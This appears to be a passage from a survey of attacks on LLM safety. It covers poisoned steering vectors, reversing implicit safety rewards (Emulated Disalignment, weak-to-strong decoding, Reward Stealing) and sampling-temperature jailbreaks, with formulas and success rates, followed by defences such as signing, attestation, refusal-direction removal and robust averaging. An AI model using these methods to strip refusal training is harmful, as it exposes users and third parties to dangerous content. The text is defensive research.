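In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found more reassuringly that steering mostly kept working until they had corrupted 10–20% of the example pairs used to compute a vector. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, and used 800 pairs for each behaviour. The effects of the three kinds of corruption they tried follow fairly directly from the arithmetic of averages.

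Replacing a fraction ε of the pairs with random text had little effect. The differences between random texts average to roughly zero, so the steering vector v shrinks to about (1 − ε)v but keeps its direction.

Swapping the labels, so that examples with the behaviour count as examples without it, does more damage. The swapped pairs contribute −v instead of v, which gives

(1 − ε)v − εv = (1 − 2ε)v

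Swapping 20% of the labels leaves the vector with 60% of its length, and swapping 40% leaves it with 20%. Its direction again stays about the same, so a user could undo most of the harm by adjusting the vector's strength after computing it. Anderson and colleagues confirmed this pattern in their measurements.

The most harmful corruption replaced pairs with examples of a different behaviour. If that behaviour has its own vector u, the result is

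v′ = (1 − ε)v + εu

which changes direction as well as length. It usually weakened the intended behaviour when the two behaviours pointed in roughly opposite directions, and it often introduced the unwanted one. In some tests on the two larger models, however, the unwanted behaviour failed to appear. Using about ten times as many examples made no meaningful difference. A robust form of averaging, which gives less weight to outlying examples, repaired much of the damage.

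### Why the two poisoning studies do not conflict

Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that changing 4–6% of the tokens in a dataset could break a model's refusals, while Anderson and colleagues found that steering tolerates corruption of 10–20% of the examples. Aidakhmetov and colleagues made about 120 edits, with at most five per text, so they must have altered at least 24 of the 40 texts. Counted in whole examples, as Anderson and colleagues did, that is corruption of at least 60%.

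Another difference is that Aidakhmetov and colleagues chose every edit for its effect on one direction in one model, while Anderson and colleagues did not optimise any of their edits against the model. They replaced examples with random text, swapped labels or ready-made examples of another behaviour.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Anderson and colleagues mainly measured how strongly the vector still produced its intended behaviour, and they did not test refusals. The studies agree on that measure, because the poisoned vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues also still produced their advertised traits. A vector can keep nearly all of its intended effect and still gain a harmful one, because an activation space with thousands of dimensions has room for both.

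The formula for mixed behaviours shows how this could happen even with crude corruption. Suppose an attacker replaces some pairs with blatant examples that favour answering harmful requests, so that u is the anti-refusal direction a. Suppose also that u is as long as v and perpendicular to it. Replacing about 18% of the pairs would give v′ a similarity of 0.22 to the anti-refusal direction, which matches the least aligned of the poisoned vectors. Its similarity to the original vector would still be 0.98, so the advertised trait would hardly change. Matching the most aligned poisoned vector, at 0.59, would require replacing about 42% of the pairs.

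On these assumptions, changing a few words per text to near-synonyms through optimised edits has the same effect as replacing 20–40% of the dataset with material that any reader would notice. The calculation also suggests that refusals could weaken within the 10–20% range in which Anderson and colleagues found steering robust. How much they would weaken depends on the model and the steering strength, and nobody appears to have measured it.

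## Can safety trained into the weights be extracted as a signal and reversed?

Safety training changes how likely a model is to give each answer, and those changes carry information about the reward behind the training. Anyone who can compare the model's probabilities before and after training can reconstruct a version of that reward and apply it with its sign reversed. This is possible even though a model aligned through its weights has no separate reward model or steering vector for an attacker to reverse.

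### The implicit reward

Ideally, RLHF turns the base model into the reward-tilted distribution. Written as an equation, this is

p_aligned(y|x) = p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the normalising total over all possible responses to prompt x. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y)/β = log(p_aligned(y|x) / p_base(y|x)) + log Z(x)

The attacker doesn't need to calculate Z(x) because it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer and cancels out when two answers are compared. The log-ratio that remains is the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. *Emulated Disalignment* takes this relation from Rafailov and colleagues, who had used it to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model.

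In the earlier worked example, the base model complied with a harmful request 70% of the time and the weight-aligned model 1% of the time. The implicit reward is then log(0.01/0.7), or −4.25, for the harmful answer and log(0.99/0.3), or 1.19, for the refusal. The gap is 5.4, the same gap that a defender's reward model would need to reduce compliance from 70% to 1%. The attacker has therefore recovered the strength of the safety reward from the two models' probabilities, without seeing the reward model.

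Applying the implicit reward to the base model with its sign reversed gives

p_reversed(y|x) ∝ p_base(y|x) · (p_base(y|x) / p_aligned(y|x))^α

where α sets the strength of the attack. With α at one, the model in the example complies 99.8% of the time, refusing about one request in 540. If the developer had trained the aligned model to comply only 0.1% of the time, the reversed model would refuse only one request in about 5,400. A developer who publishes both the base model and the aligned one therefore also publishes a reversible safety signal, and better safety training makes the signal stronger.

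The derivation assumes that training reached its ideal solution and that the reward concerned only safety. In practice, chat training also rewards clear writing and following instructions, so reversing the implicit reward has the same drawback as reversing a reward model for overall quality. *Emulated Disalignment* tested the implicit reward on human-compared pairs of responses to harmful requests and found that it tended to be lower for the harmful response than for the safe one, so the signal does reflect safety, among other things.

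### Emulated Disalignment

*Emulated Disalignment* turned the formula into an attack that needs no training. The exact formula applies to whole responses, so the attack approximates it by applying the same ratio to each token. The attacker needs both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which the models must share.

The attack targets the base model, which has no safety training, so the experiment tests whether a reversed safety signal makes an unaligned model more harmful than it already is. It used four pairs of older models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the base models a system prompt telling them to be malicious, then sent them harmful and harmless requests from three datasets. Two automated classifiers judged the answers. Across the 48 combinations of model, dataset, type of request and judge, the attack had the highest rate of harmful answers in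 43. All five exceptions involved harmful requests judged by OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores the answer without the request.

The table shows the average share of harmful answers across all datasets and both judges. In the fourth column, the formula uses the base model with a benign system prompt in place of the aligned model.

| Model family | Aligned model, malicious prompt | Base model, malicious prompt | Base model contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment |
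|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The attack increased the harmfulness of the base models by between 64% (Llama 1) and 110% (Alpaca), which the paper summarizes as doubling it. For those two families, more than half of the increase came from contrasting the base model with itself, which involves no safety-trained model. Using the aligned model added another 6 to 10 points in each family.

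The researchers also ran a controlled experiment to test whether better safety training makes a model more harmful when reversed. They trained seven aligned versions of one base model, each with a stronger safety reward than the last, then reversed each of them during generation. For comparison, they trained seven more versions directly to be harmful. Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful its reversed version became, and the reversed versions were more harmful than the directly trained ones.

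The pattern broke down for the most strongly aligned models. Their reversed versions tended to give very short answers and were much less harmful than the directly trained models. The researchers suspect that the token-by-token approximation fails for these models. Similarly, with the public models, strengthening the attack first increased the rate of harmful answers and then reduced it, as in reward hacking. So the formula's prediction that a safer model always gives a more dangerous reversal holds only up to a point. The researchers measured harm in this test with a reward model trained on the same preference data as the models, which is a weaker check than independent judges.

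They conclude that developers should reconsider how openly they release models, including safety-aligned ones. Withholding an aligned model's base version would help less than the formula suggests, because the two models need not come from the same developer. Llama 1's base model gave harmful answers 33.5% of the time when paired with Llama 2's chat model, slightly more often than when paired with its own aligned version.

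### Steering a large model with two small ones

An attacker who wants a large model's abilities may have only its aligned version, or may not want to run two large models at once. The weak-to-strong attack by Zhao and colleagues takes the signal from a pair of small models instead:

P(token) ∝ P_large(token) · (P_small, unsafe(token) / P_small, safe(token))^α

This is the DExperts formula with a harmful model as the expert. The attack requires the large model's scores for every token, and all three models must share a vocabulary. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter target adds about 20% to the computation.

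The meaning of the ratio depends on the unsafe model. If the unsafe model is the base from which the small safe model was trained, the log of the ratio is the safe model's implicit reward with its sign reversed, so the attack is inversion. If the attacker has fine-tuned the unsafe model on harmful answers, the ratio is a new signal, so the attack is substitution. Zhao and colleagues tried both on Llama 2, using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

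| Unsafe small model | Success on Llama 2 13B | Success on Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Untuned base model | 39.8% | 35.7% |

The paper's main result, a success rate of over 99%, required the attacker to train a small model to be harmful. Reversing existing safety training succeeded less than half as often.

The 99% figure covers five models from three organisations, but some of them already failed to refuse most requests without any attack. By the same keyword measure, the rate without the attack was 92% for the InternLM model, 85% for Vicuna and 68% for Baichuan 2. The Llama 2 results are more informative, because its two models failed to refuse at most 1.3% of requests without the attack.

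A small model can steer a much larger one toward harmful answers because, as with the compliance and JSON vectors, the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that the token probabilities of a safe and an unsafe Llama 2 model converged as a harmful answer went on, so the ratio in the formula moves toward one and the large model's own probabilities mostly determine the rest of the answer.

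The large model also contributes its own knowledge. GPT-4 gave answers from the unsafe 7-billion-parameter model an average harm score of 3.47, compared with 4.07 for answers from the attacked 70-billion-parameter model. The attack still succeeded 74% of the time on the largest Llama 2 when it used a pruned model with 1.3 billion parameters, under 2% of the target's size.

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B briefly to make 200 known harmful answers less likely. In their introduction, they say this cut attack success by 20%. Their detailed results show reductions of 20–40% for attacks that alter settings such as the randomness of sampling, but only 5–10% for the weak-to-strong attack that prompted the defence. That attack's success rate fell from 99% to around 90%, so the defence hardly protects against it. The training lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems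 by less than one point.

### Estimating the reward from a model's answers

Both of these attacks read the signal from the probabilities of matched models. In the Reward Stealing Attack, published in October 2026, Qian and colleagues estimate it from text. The attacker collects an aligned model's answers to harmful prompts and trains a reward model to tell them apart from the answers of a second model, which they call the actor. The reward of a text is

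R(text) = θ · Φ(text)

where Φ(text) is the final activation of a small language model that reads the text, and θ is a list of numbers to learn. Each training step moves θ in the direction

average Φ(aligned model's answers) − average Φ(actor's answers)

This is a difference of means, like the one that gives a steering vector. The attacker then trains the actor to score higher on R, which makes its answers more like the aligned model's. The reward model then has to detect subtler differences between the two. The steps alternate until the actor's answers largely match the aligned model's.

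The actor has the same role as the base model in the log-ratio. In the main experiment it starts as the unaligned Llama 3.1 8B, and a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point, so the reward has to account for whatever safety training added. Qian and colleagues write that they recover the reward "solely from" the aligned model's behaviour. They take nothing else from the aligned model, but the attacker also needs the weights of another model and the means to train it. The training took about 14 minutes on a single high-end GPU.

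To attack a target, the program scores each of the likeliest next tokens with the reward model and subtracts the result:

log P_attack(token) = log P_target(token) − α · R(text so far + token) + constant

This is ARGS with its sign reversed. The program reduces α for tokens that barely change the reward, so most ordinary words are the ones the target model would have chosen anyway. Because the reward model takes text as input, the target can have a different vocabulary and come from a different developer.

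The method also worked with a safety-trained actor. When Qian and colleagues used the aligned Llama 3.1 8B as the actor and learned the reward from a Qwen model's answers, the reward achieved a success rate of 83.2% on Llama, compared with 85.2% in the main experiment.

That result also casts some doubt on the idea that the attack steals something private to a model. If a reward learned from Qwen works almost as well on Llama as one learned from Llama itself, it probably captures what the two models' refusals have in common and little that is specific to either. A much simpler version, which trained the reward model against a fixed actor, reached 74.8% on Llama 3.1 8B but only 25.7% on Qwen 2.5 14B. Qian and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative of downloading a public safety reward model and reversing it. So they show that a reward estimated from answers can be used in an attack,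 but not that an attacker gains much by extracting one.

### The older attacks on newer models

Qian and colleagues also ran versions of both older attacks on models released after the original studies. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests whose response contained no refusal phrase. The Reward Stealing Attack used the same reward, learned from Llama 3.1 8B, for every model. The last column gives the average severity of that attack's answers, which a language model rated from 1 to 5.

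| Target | Emulated disalignment | Weak-to-strong | Reward stealing | Severity with reward stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% | 2.29 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.5% | 68.8% | 67.7% | 1.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% | 1.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.1% | 21.9% | 46.3% | 1.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.3% | 18.8% | 48.5% | 1.24 |

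The weak-to-strong attack had succeeded more than 99% of the time on Llama 2, but its success rate was about 80% on Llama 3.1, about 20% on Qwen 2.5 and under 6% on Gemma 2. Model age can't fully explain these differences, since all the models in the table date from 2024. How each developer trains its models seems to matter at least as much.

The reruns may also understate the older attacks. The original emulated disalignment attack steered a base model, whereas the rerun took the signal from a small pair of models and applied it to a large aligned one, which is harder. For the weak-to-strong attack, Qian and colleagues describe fine-tuning a small model to be harmful, but they list an untuned base model as the unsafe one. On Llama 2, the choice between the two made the difference between 99% and less than 40%. The small models they list for attacking Gemma 2 come from the first Gemma generation,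 so they may have been a poor match for Gemma 2.

The text from the weak-to-strong rerun was also often garbled. On Llama 3.1 8B its apparently successful answers had an average perplexity of 838, compared with 19 for the Reward Stealing Attack. A better-tuned version would probably do better. Some of the answers behind the rerun's 82% success rate may also be gibberish that contained no refusal phrase.

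The order was the same on Qwen3 14B, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, the rates were 29.5% for emulated disalignment, 45.0% for weak-to-strong and 54.5% for reward stealing.

### Success rate and severity

On Qwen 2.5 14B, the new attack succeeded more than twice as often as either older attack, but the model's answers averaged only 1.24 in severity. A rating of 1 means the model declined or changed the subject, and 2 means it gave a warning or general, inoffensive information. Only answers rated 4 or 5 contain explicitly prohibited content, and only those rated 5 fully do what the user asked.

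With an average score of 1.24, at most 8% of the answers could have been seriously harmful (rated 4 or above), because each such answer scores at least 3 points above the minimum of 1 (0.24 divided by 3 is 8%). At most 6% could have scored 5. The attack removed the refusal phrases from nearly half of the answers, but at least 92% of all answers still contained nothing explicitly prohibited.

The same problem affects the claim that the reward transfers to other model families. It partly transfers when success is judged by refusal phrases. By severity on AdvBench, the attack works well on the model it learned from and moderately well on that model's larger sibling, but every Gemma and Qwen model in the table averaged below 1.5. Their severity was somewhat higher on HarmBench, reaching 2.13 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

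Qian and colleagues' tables also omit the models' scores without any attack, so readers can't tell how much of each success rate the attack caused. The two measures are not always consistent. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack had a success rate of 15.5% on HarmBench and an average severity of 2.39. If every refusal scored 1 and every success scored 5, the average would be only 1.62. Either the severity figures leave out refusals, or the judge and the phrase list classify refusals differently. If the severity figures leave out refusals, the 8% limit for Qwen 2.5 14B applies only to the answers counted as successes, and the share of all requests that got a seriously harmful answer is under 4%.

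### Access to token probabilities

None of the three attacks works through prompts alone, but they differ in how much the attacker needs to see.

| Attack | To build the signal | From the target during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated disalignment | An aligned model that shares the target's vocabulary | Scores for every token |
| Weak-to-strong | A safe and an unsafe small model with the target's vocabulary | Scores for every token |
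| Reward stealing | Text from an aligned model, and another model to train | Scores for the likeliest tokens |

An attacker with an open-weight model has all of this. They could also fine-tune or abliterate the model, so the main advantage of these attacks is that they leave a large model's weights unchanged, and any training they need is on small models.

Hosted services show much less. Where OpenAI returns token probabilities, it gives them only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This rules out the older attacks in their original form, but the Reward Stealing Attack works with a short list of candidates. Qian and colleagues tried it through OpenAI's interface and report success rates on AdvBench of 75.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.7% for GPT-4o. Both models are years old, and the GPT-4o result suggests the attack was already weak against the better-defended model.

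OpenAI's strongest models have since stopped providing even the short list. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for token probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed token probabilities among the features its reasoning models did not support in 2025, along with the setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. That setting would have given an attacker another way to steer the output.

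Anthropic has gone further in one respect. According to its *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using OpenAI's software with Claude, the service ignores requests for token probabilities, and newer Claude models reject attempts to lower the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that trying a range of temperatures was enough to bypass Llama 2 13B's refusals 94% of the time.

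These restrictions prevent attackers from steering the hosted model's own output. They don't prevent anyone from learning a reward from the model, because that requires only ordinary answers to harmful prompts, which any chat service provides. An attacker could in principle collect refusals from a closed model and use the resulting reward against an open one. Qian and colleagues learned rewards only from open models, and since those already supply a usable signal, an attacker would have little reason to use a closed model.

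## Can a bad signal be caught or cleaned before it is used?

An operator who controls the serving system can check where a steering signal came from, remove harmful components from it and test the steered model before release. Researchers have tested the cleaning methods on real steering vectors, but most of the integrity checks are made for model weights or safety filters, and nobody appears to have evaluated them on steering signals. People who run their own copy of an open-weight model can skip all of these defences.

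### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different string. An operator who records the hash of an approved vector can therefore detect any later change to the file. To add a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed that exact file.

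The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a signing format for machine-learning models. The format lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one signature covers the list. According to OpenSSF, the accompanying software handles models of any format and size, so an operator could presumably sign a vector or a reward model the same way. The signer can use a plain key, a company's own certificates or the public signing service Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of the software, describes how the user checks a signature against the identity the publisher claims.

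Cryptographically signing only the vector would not stop inversion, because an intruder can reverse the sign of α without changing the vector, which still passes the check. The signature also has to cover the settings file that holds the sign and strength, and ideally the code that applies them.

The steering libraries that Yan and colleagues audited lack these checks, so an operator would have to add them. Four of the eight, including llama.cpp's control vectors, at least avoid executing code hidden in the files they load. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate that could combine such checks. It verifies a file's signatures and the records of how it was made, scans it for dangerous contents, and then admits, quarantines or blocks it.

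A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be unsafe, because a malicious supplier can sign a poisoned vector like any other. File signatures also cover only stored files, as Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An intruder could change the vector after the server has loaded it, without touching the signed file.

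### Recomputing the vector

A supplier can offer more evidence by publishing the example texts with the vector, so that the operator can recompute the vector from them. If the results match, the supplier did not build the vector from something else and mislabel it. But the poisoning attack of Aidakhmetov and colleagues passes this check, because the texts themselves are malicious.

The operator then has to judge the texts, which is difficult even for a capable model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a calibration set and none of the harmless ones, but it flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those 17 were versions of one text about explaining a refrigerator to a child, in which the word swaps had accidentally produced disturbing phrases. An attacker could run the same screen and redo any texts it flagged.

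Avoiding outside texts may be easier. The vectors in that study came from only 20 pairs of short texts, and an operator who wants answers in Spanish could write that many in an afternoon. This would prevent dataset poisoning, although the operator's own vector might still weaken refusals by accident.

### Proving what the server ran

If the operator's own software checks the hashes, an intruder who controls that software can fake the result. Hardware attestation moves the check into the processor. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the administrator. When a program starts inside it, the hardware records the program's hash and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. A customer or auditor can then compare that hash with the published program's hash.

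Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that a safety filter had run. A public program containing the filter sits between the user and a developer's private AI agent. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement that contains the program's hash and

d = Hash(x, y)

where x is the user's request and y is the response. If the developer alters the filter, the program's hash no longer matches the published one. If anyone alters the response, d no longer matches the text that the user received. The researchers simulated both kinds of tampering, as well as changes to the signed statement, and verification caught all 210 attempts. The protection made filtering and answering 25–38% slower, and the computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

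Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. Their content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material, and a dishonest developer could study the public filter to learn how to get past it. Similarly, attestation would show that the server applied a steering vector even if that vector was poisoned.

Attesting a steering vector would also take more computing, because the vector acts inside the model, which would have to run in the protected environment. The agent in that experiment sent its requests to an outside model, so no language model had to run there. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B in a protected environment that required ordinary processors. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The paper's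 introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, which compares ordinary processors with graphics chips before adding the overhead of protection. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. Users must still trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such environments.

The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (November 2026) uses protected graphics chips. Its server verifies the chip, compares the model's weights, tokenizer and configuration with hashes fixed in the attested software, and only then lets vLLM load the model. An operator could have the server check a steering vector and its settings in the same way. *KNOX* (2026) similarly binds an AI agent's rules to the user's prompt so that nobody can swap in more permissive rules later.

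*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) makes the proposal closest to steering. Servers would commit to hashes of the rules that alter activations, token probabilities, sampling and filtering, and would keep a signed log of every change. This would cover all the signals discussed so far, but it is an untested concept.

An operator who rents computing from another company might use a lighter method. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews TOPLOC, in which the host commits to compact hashes of the model's intermediate activations. These hashes tolerate small rounding differences but reveal a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. An unauthorised steering vector also changes the activations, so the hashes should reveal it too, but the review mentions no test of this.

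### Projecting out the refusal direction

If a vector comes from an untrusted source, the operator can try to clean it. The simplest method is the directional ablation of Arditi and colleagues, applied to the vector instead of the model's activations:

v_clean = v − (r̂ · v) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction with length one. Suppose again that each activation has two numbers, the first of which measures refusal, so that r̂ is (1, 0). A poisoned formatting vector of (−2, 3) changes the format but also pushes the model away from refusing. Its dot product with r̂ is −2, so projection gives

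(−2, 3) − (−2) · (1, 0) = (0, 3)

The formatting effect remains, and the push against refusal is gone.

When Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied this to their poisoned vectors, the attack success rate fell by 27 points on average. Projection reversed about 82% of the rise that poisoning had caused, and the advertised trait changed by at most 9 points. Projection had little effect on clean vectors, so an operator could reasonably apply it to every vector. But the test favoured the defence, because the researchers removed the same estimate of the refusal direction that their attack had targeted. An operator would have to estimate the direction from different prompts, and the match would be less exact.

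An operator can also reject any vector that points too strongly away from refusal. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knows the threshold and stays below it. They tested only Llama's lowercase vector, for which the attack success rate was 55% with no threshold and 4% with the clean vector. When the threshold for similarity to the anti-refusal direction was 0.10, the attack succeeded about 6% of the time, and at 0.30 it succeeded 8% of the time. A threshold of 0.30 would still be too lenient in general, because another of their poisoned vectors had a similarity of just 0.22 and succeeded at least 20% of the time. The attacker in this test also targeted only one refusal direction, and a more capable attacker could look for other directions that weaken refusals.

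*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that projection helps much less when an unpoisoned vector weakens refusals by accident. This is probably because poisoning turns a vector toward one known direction, while an unpoisoned vector can affect refusals through several.

In the two-number example, suppose refusal really depends on the direction (0.8, −0.6), and (1, 0) only approximates it. The original vector has a dot product of −3.4 with the true direction. After projecting out (1, 0), the dot product is still −1.8, so more than half of the damage remains. Projecting out the true direction instead would leave (0.72, 0.96), which does no damage but keeps only a third of the formatting effect. A defender therefore needs a direction that accounts for the damage and overlaps little with the trait.

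### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a paper subtitled *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, find such a direction by optimisation. Their method, CAST, removes the part of the vector along a learned direction and then restores the vector's original length. To find the direction, it minimises

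L_safety + λ₁ (L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂ (L_refusal − ε₂)

L_safety measures how much less likely the steered model is than the unsteered one to use refusal words on harmful requests. L_effect measures how much the model's output with the cleaned vector differs from its output with the original vector on prompts that bring out the trait. L_refusal measures any added tendency to refuse harmless requests. The limits ε₁ and ε₂ are the highest values of L_effect and L_refusal that the developer will accept, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise automatically whenever a limit is exceeded.

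Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci removed them for one vector on Llama 8B, attack success fell by about 2 more points, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 50 points higher than without steering.

They tested vectors for three behaviours (power-seeking, self-awareness and accepting correction) on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average attack success rate.

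| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction projected out | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Ordinary projection undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the rise in the three models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. Removing that direction also worked on three automated jailbreaks left out of training. On average, the cleaned vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. They raised the false refusal rate on borderline harmless requests by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors.

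Refusal seems to involve several directions, so removing more of them could lower attack success further. On Qwen 7B, removing two instead of one lowered it by another 2 points, but the power-seeking vector lost more than half of its effect.

Each vector needs its own search, which took 90 minutes on one high-end GPU for the smaller models. But the learned directions overlap, and removing the average of the three from a separate sycophancy vector cut the rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. None of these vectors was poisoned, and nobody appears to have tested CAST on a poisoned vector or against an attacker who designs one to withstand it.

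### Averaging that discounts outliers

An operator who has the example texts can also compute the vector in a way that resists bad examples. Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary averages with a robust mean that Lee and Valiant published in 2022. The method uses the ordinary average to locate the central part of the data, gives examples outside it less weight the farther away they are, and then averages again. Suppose nine examples have the value 0 and a corrupted one has the value 10. The ordinary average is 1. If the corrupted example counts a tenth as much as the others, the average drops to about 0.11.

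When random text replaced up to 30% of the examples, this method steered as well as a vector computed from the good examples alone. When labels were swapped instead, it nearly matched that vector until the corruption reached 40%. It also worked well when the corrupted examples came from a behaviour that pointed in roughly the opposite direction, and it had almost no effect on clean data.

The robust mean was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. When Anderson and colleagues corrupted a wealth-seeking dataset with power-seeking examples, it treated genuine examples as the outliers and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour. Other robust estimators mostly did no better than the ordinary average, and some found no outliers. The researchers suspect that the activations don't have the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and that there are too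 few examples for the number of dimensions.

Robust averaging would probably not stop Aidakhmetov and colleagues' near-synonym attack, although nobody appears to have tested this defence against it. The attacker alters most of the texts slightly, so the poisoned examples form the centre of the data instead of its edge.

### Testing the model with the signal on

Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that users must test a shared vector on adversarial requests as well as on the ordinary ones it is meant for. Li and Kasneci's results show that the outcome depends heavily on which adversarial requests the tester chooses. At the highest strength they tried, the original vectors raised attack success on Qwen 7B by only 2 points for plain harmful requests, but by 27 points when the prompt also forbade refusals. On Llama 8B, plain requests were enough to reveal the problem, with a rise of 24 points.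 When the sign was reversed, attack success on Llama barely changed for plain requests but rose by 24 points for one automated jailbreak. An operator should test with both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, using the sign and strength that the finished product will use.

The number of requests also matters. If 100 harmful requests produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

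Refusal tests can't detect a payload that has nothing to do with refusal. Yan and colleagues compared their brand-promoting plug-in with an honest version that only strengthened refusals. The two had identical refusal rates on all five models, between 96% and 100%. Comparing ordinary answers with the plug-in on and off would have exposed the brand promotion. On the smallest Llama model, for example, 4% of answers to neutral consumer questions mentioned Mercedes with the plug-in off, and 73% did with it on. But a tester checking a safety tool might not think to ask such questions.

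Yan and colleagues also propose a defence that suppresses unusual changes to the activations during generation. They state that it reduces their attack's success by 80%, but they don't describe the experiment behind that figure, so it is hard to assess.

An operator can test a reward model's scores directly before using it to steer a model. The poisoned reward models of Puri and Prakash did well on a general benchmark but failed badly on pairs of sound and harmful advice. A test using a few hundred such pairs, on the subjects where bad advice would be most dangerous, would be easy to run and informative.

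### Locking the settings and refusing to run without them

The remaining defences are sound engineering practice, but nobody appears to have tested them on steering signals. The server should store the signal's sign and strength and ignore any values sent with a request. The operator should also choose the strength independently, because the attacker in the poisoned-dataset study recommends whichever plausible strength makes the jailbreak work best. None of the eight libraries that Yan and colleagues audited limits the size of a vector, so the operator would have to add a limit, like a cap on a reward.

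If a safety signal is missing or fails its hash check, the server should refuse to generate. Otherwise, an intruder could remove the safeguard by deleting one file. Schnabl and colleagues apply this rule to model weights, and their system stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Refusing to generate lets an intruder take the whole service offline by corrupting the signal file, but an outage is usually better than running without a safety signal, because an operator will notice it much sooner. If a vector only changes the tone of a model with good weight-level alignment, though, running without it is safer than running with a corrupted copy.

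A file check at startup can't detect a vector that loads correctly but never reaches the model, whether because of a bug or because someone has edited the code. To catch this, the server could regularly run a few fixed prompts with and without steering and compare the activations at the point where it adds the vector. The difference should equal α · v. A difference of zero would show that the vector was removed, −α · v would show that it was inverted, and anything else would suggest that it was replaced. An insider who can edit both the settings and this test could defeat it, so someone else should hold the signing keys and control the test.

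## Can a model be trained to notice or resist hostile steering?

An operator's checks on a steering signal protect only the systems that the operator controls, whereas a defence trained into the model's weights would be part of every copy of the model. Researchers have studied two abilities that might provide such a defence. A model could *notice* that someone has changed its activations and report it, or it could *resist* by behaving as it would have without the change. A model that notices a hostile vector may still do what the vector pushes it to do.

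### Noticing an added vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report when someone had added a steering vector to their activations and to name the concept it stood for. They made the training vectors from 500 concepts, such as London. They also trained the models on prompts with no vector and prompts with a random vector, which the models learned not to report.

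On 121 concepts absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept for 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. Before training, no model detected more than about 8%. None of the trained models raised a false alarm on the main test's 125 prompts without a vector, but one did on 4–6% of such prompts in a side experiment, so the true false-alarm rate may not be zero.

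How easily a detector can spot a vector depends on how far the vector moves the activations compared with how much they vary anyway. If that variation follows a bell curve, the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

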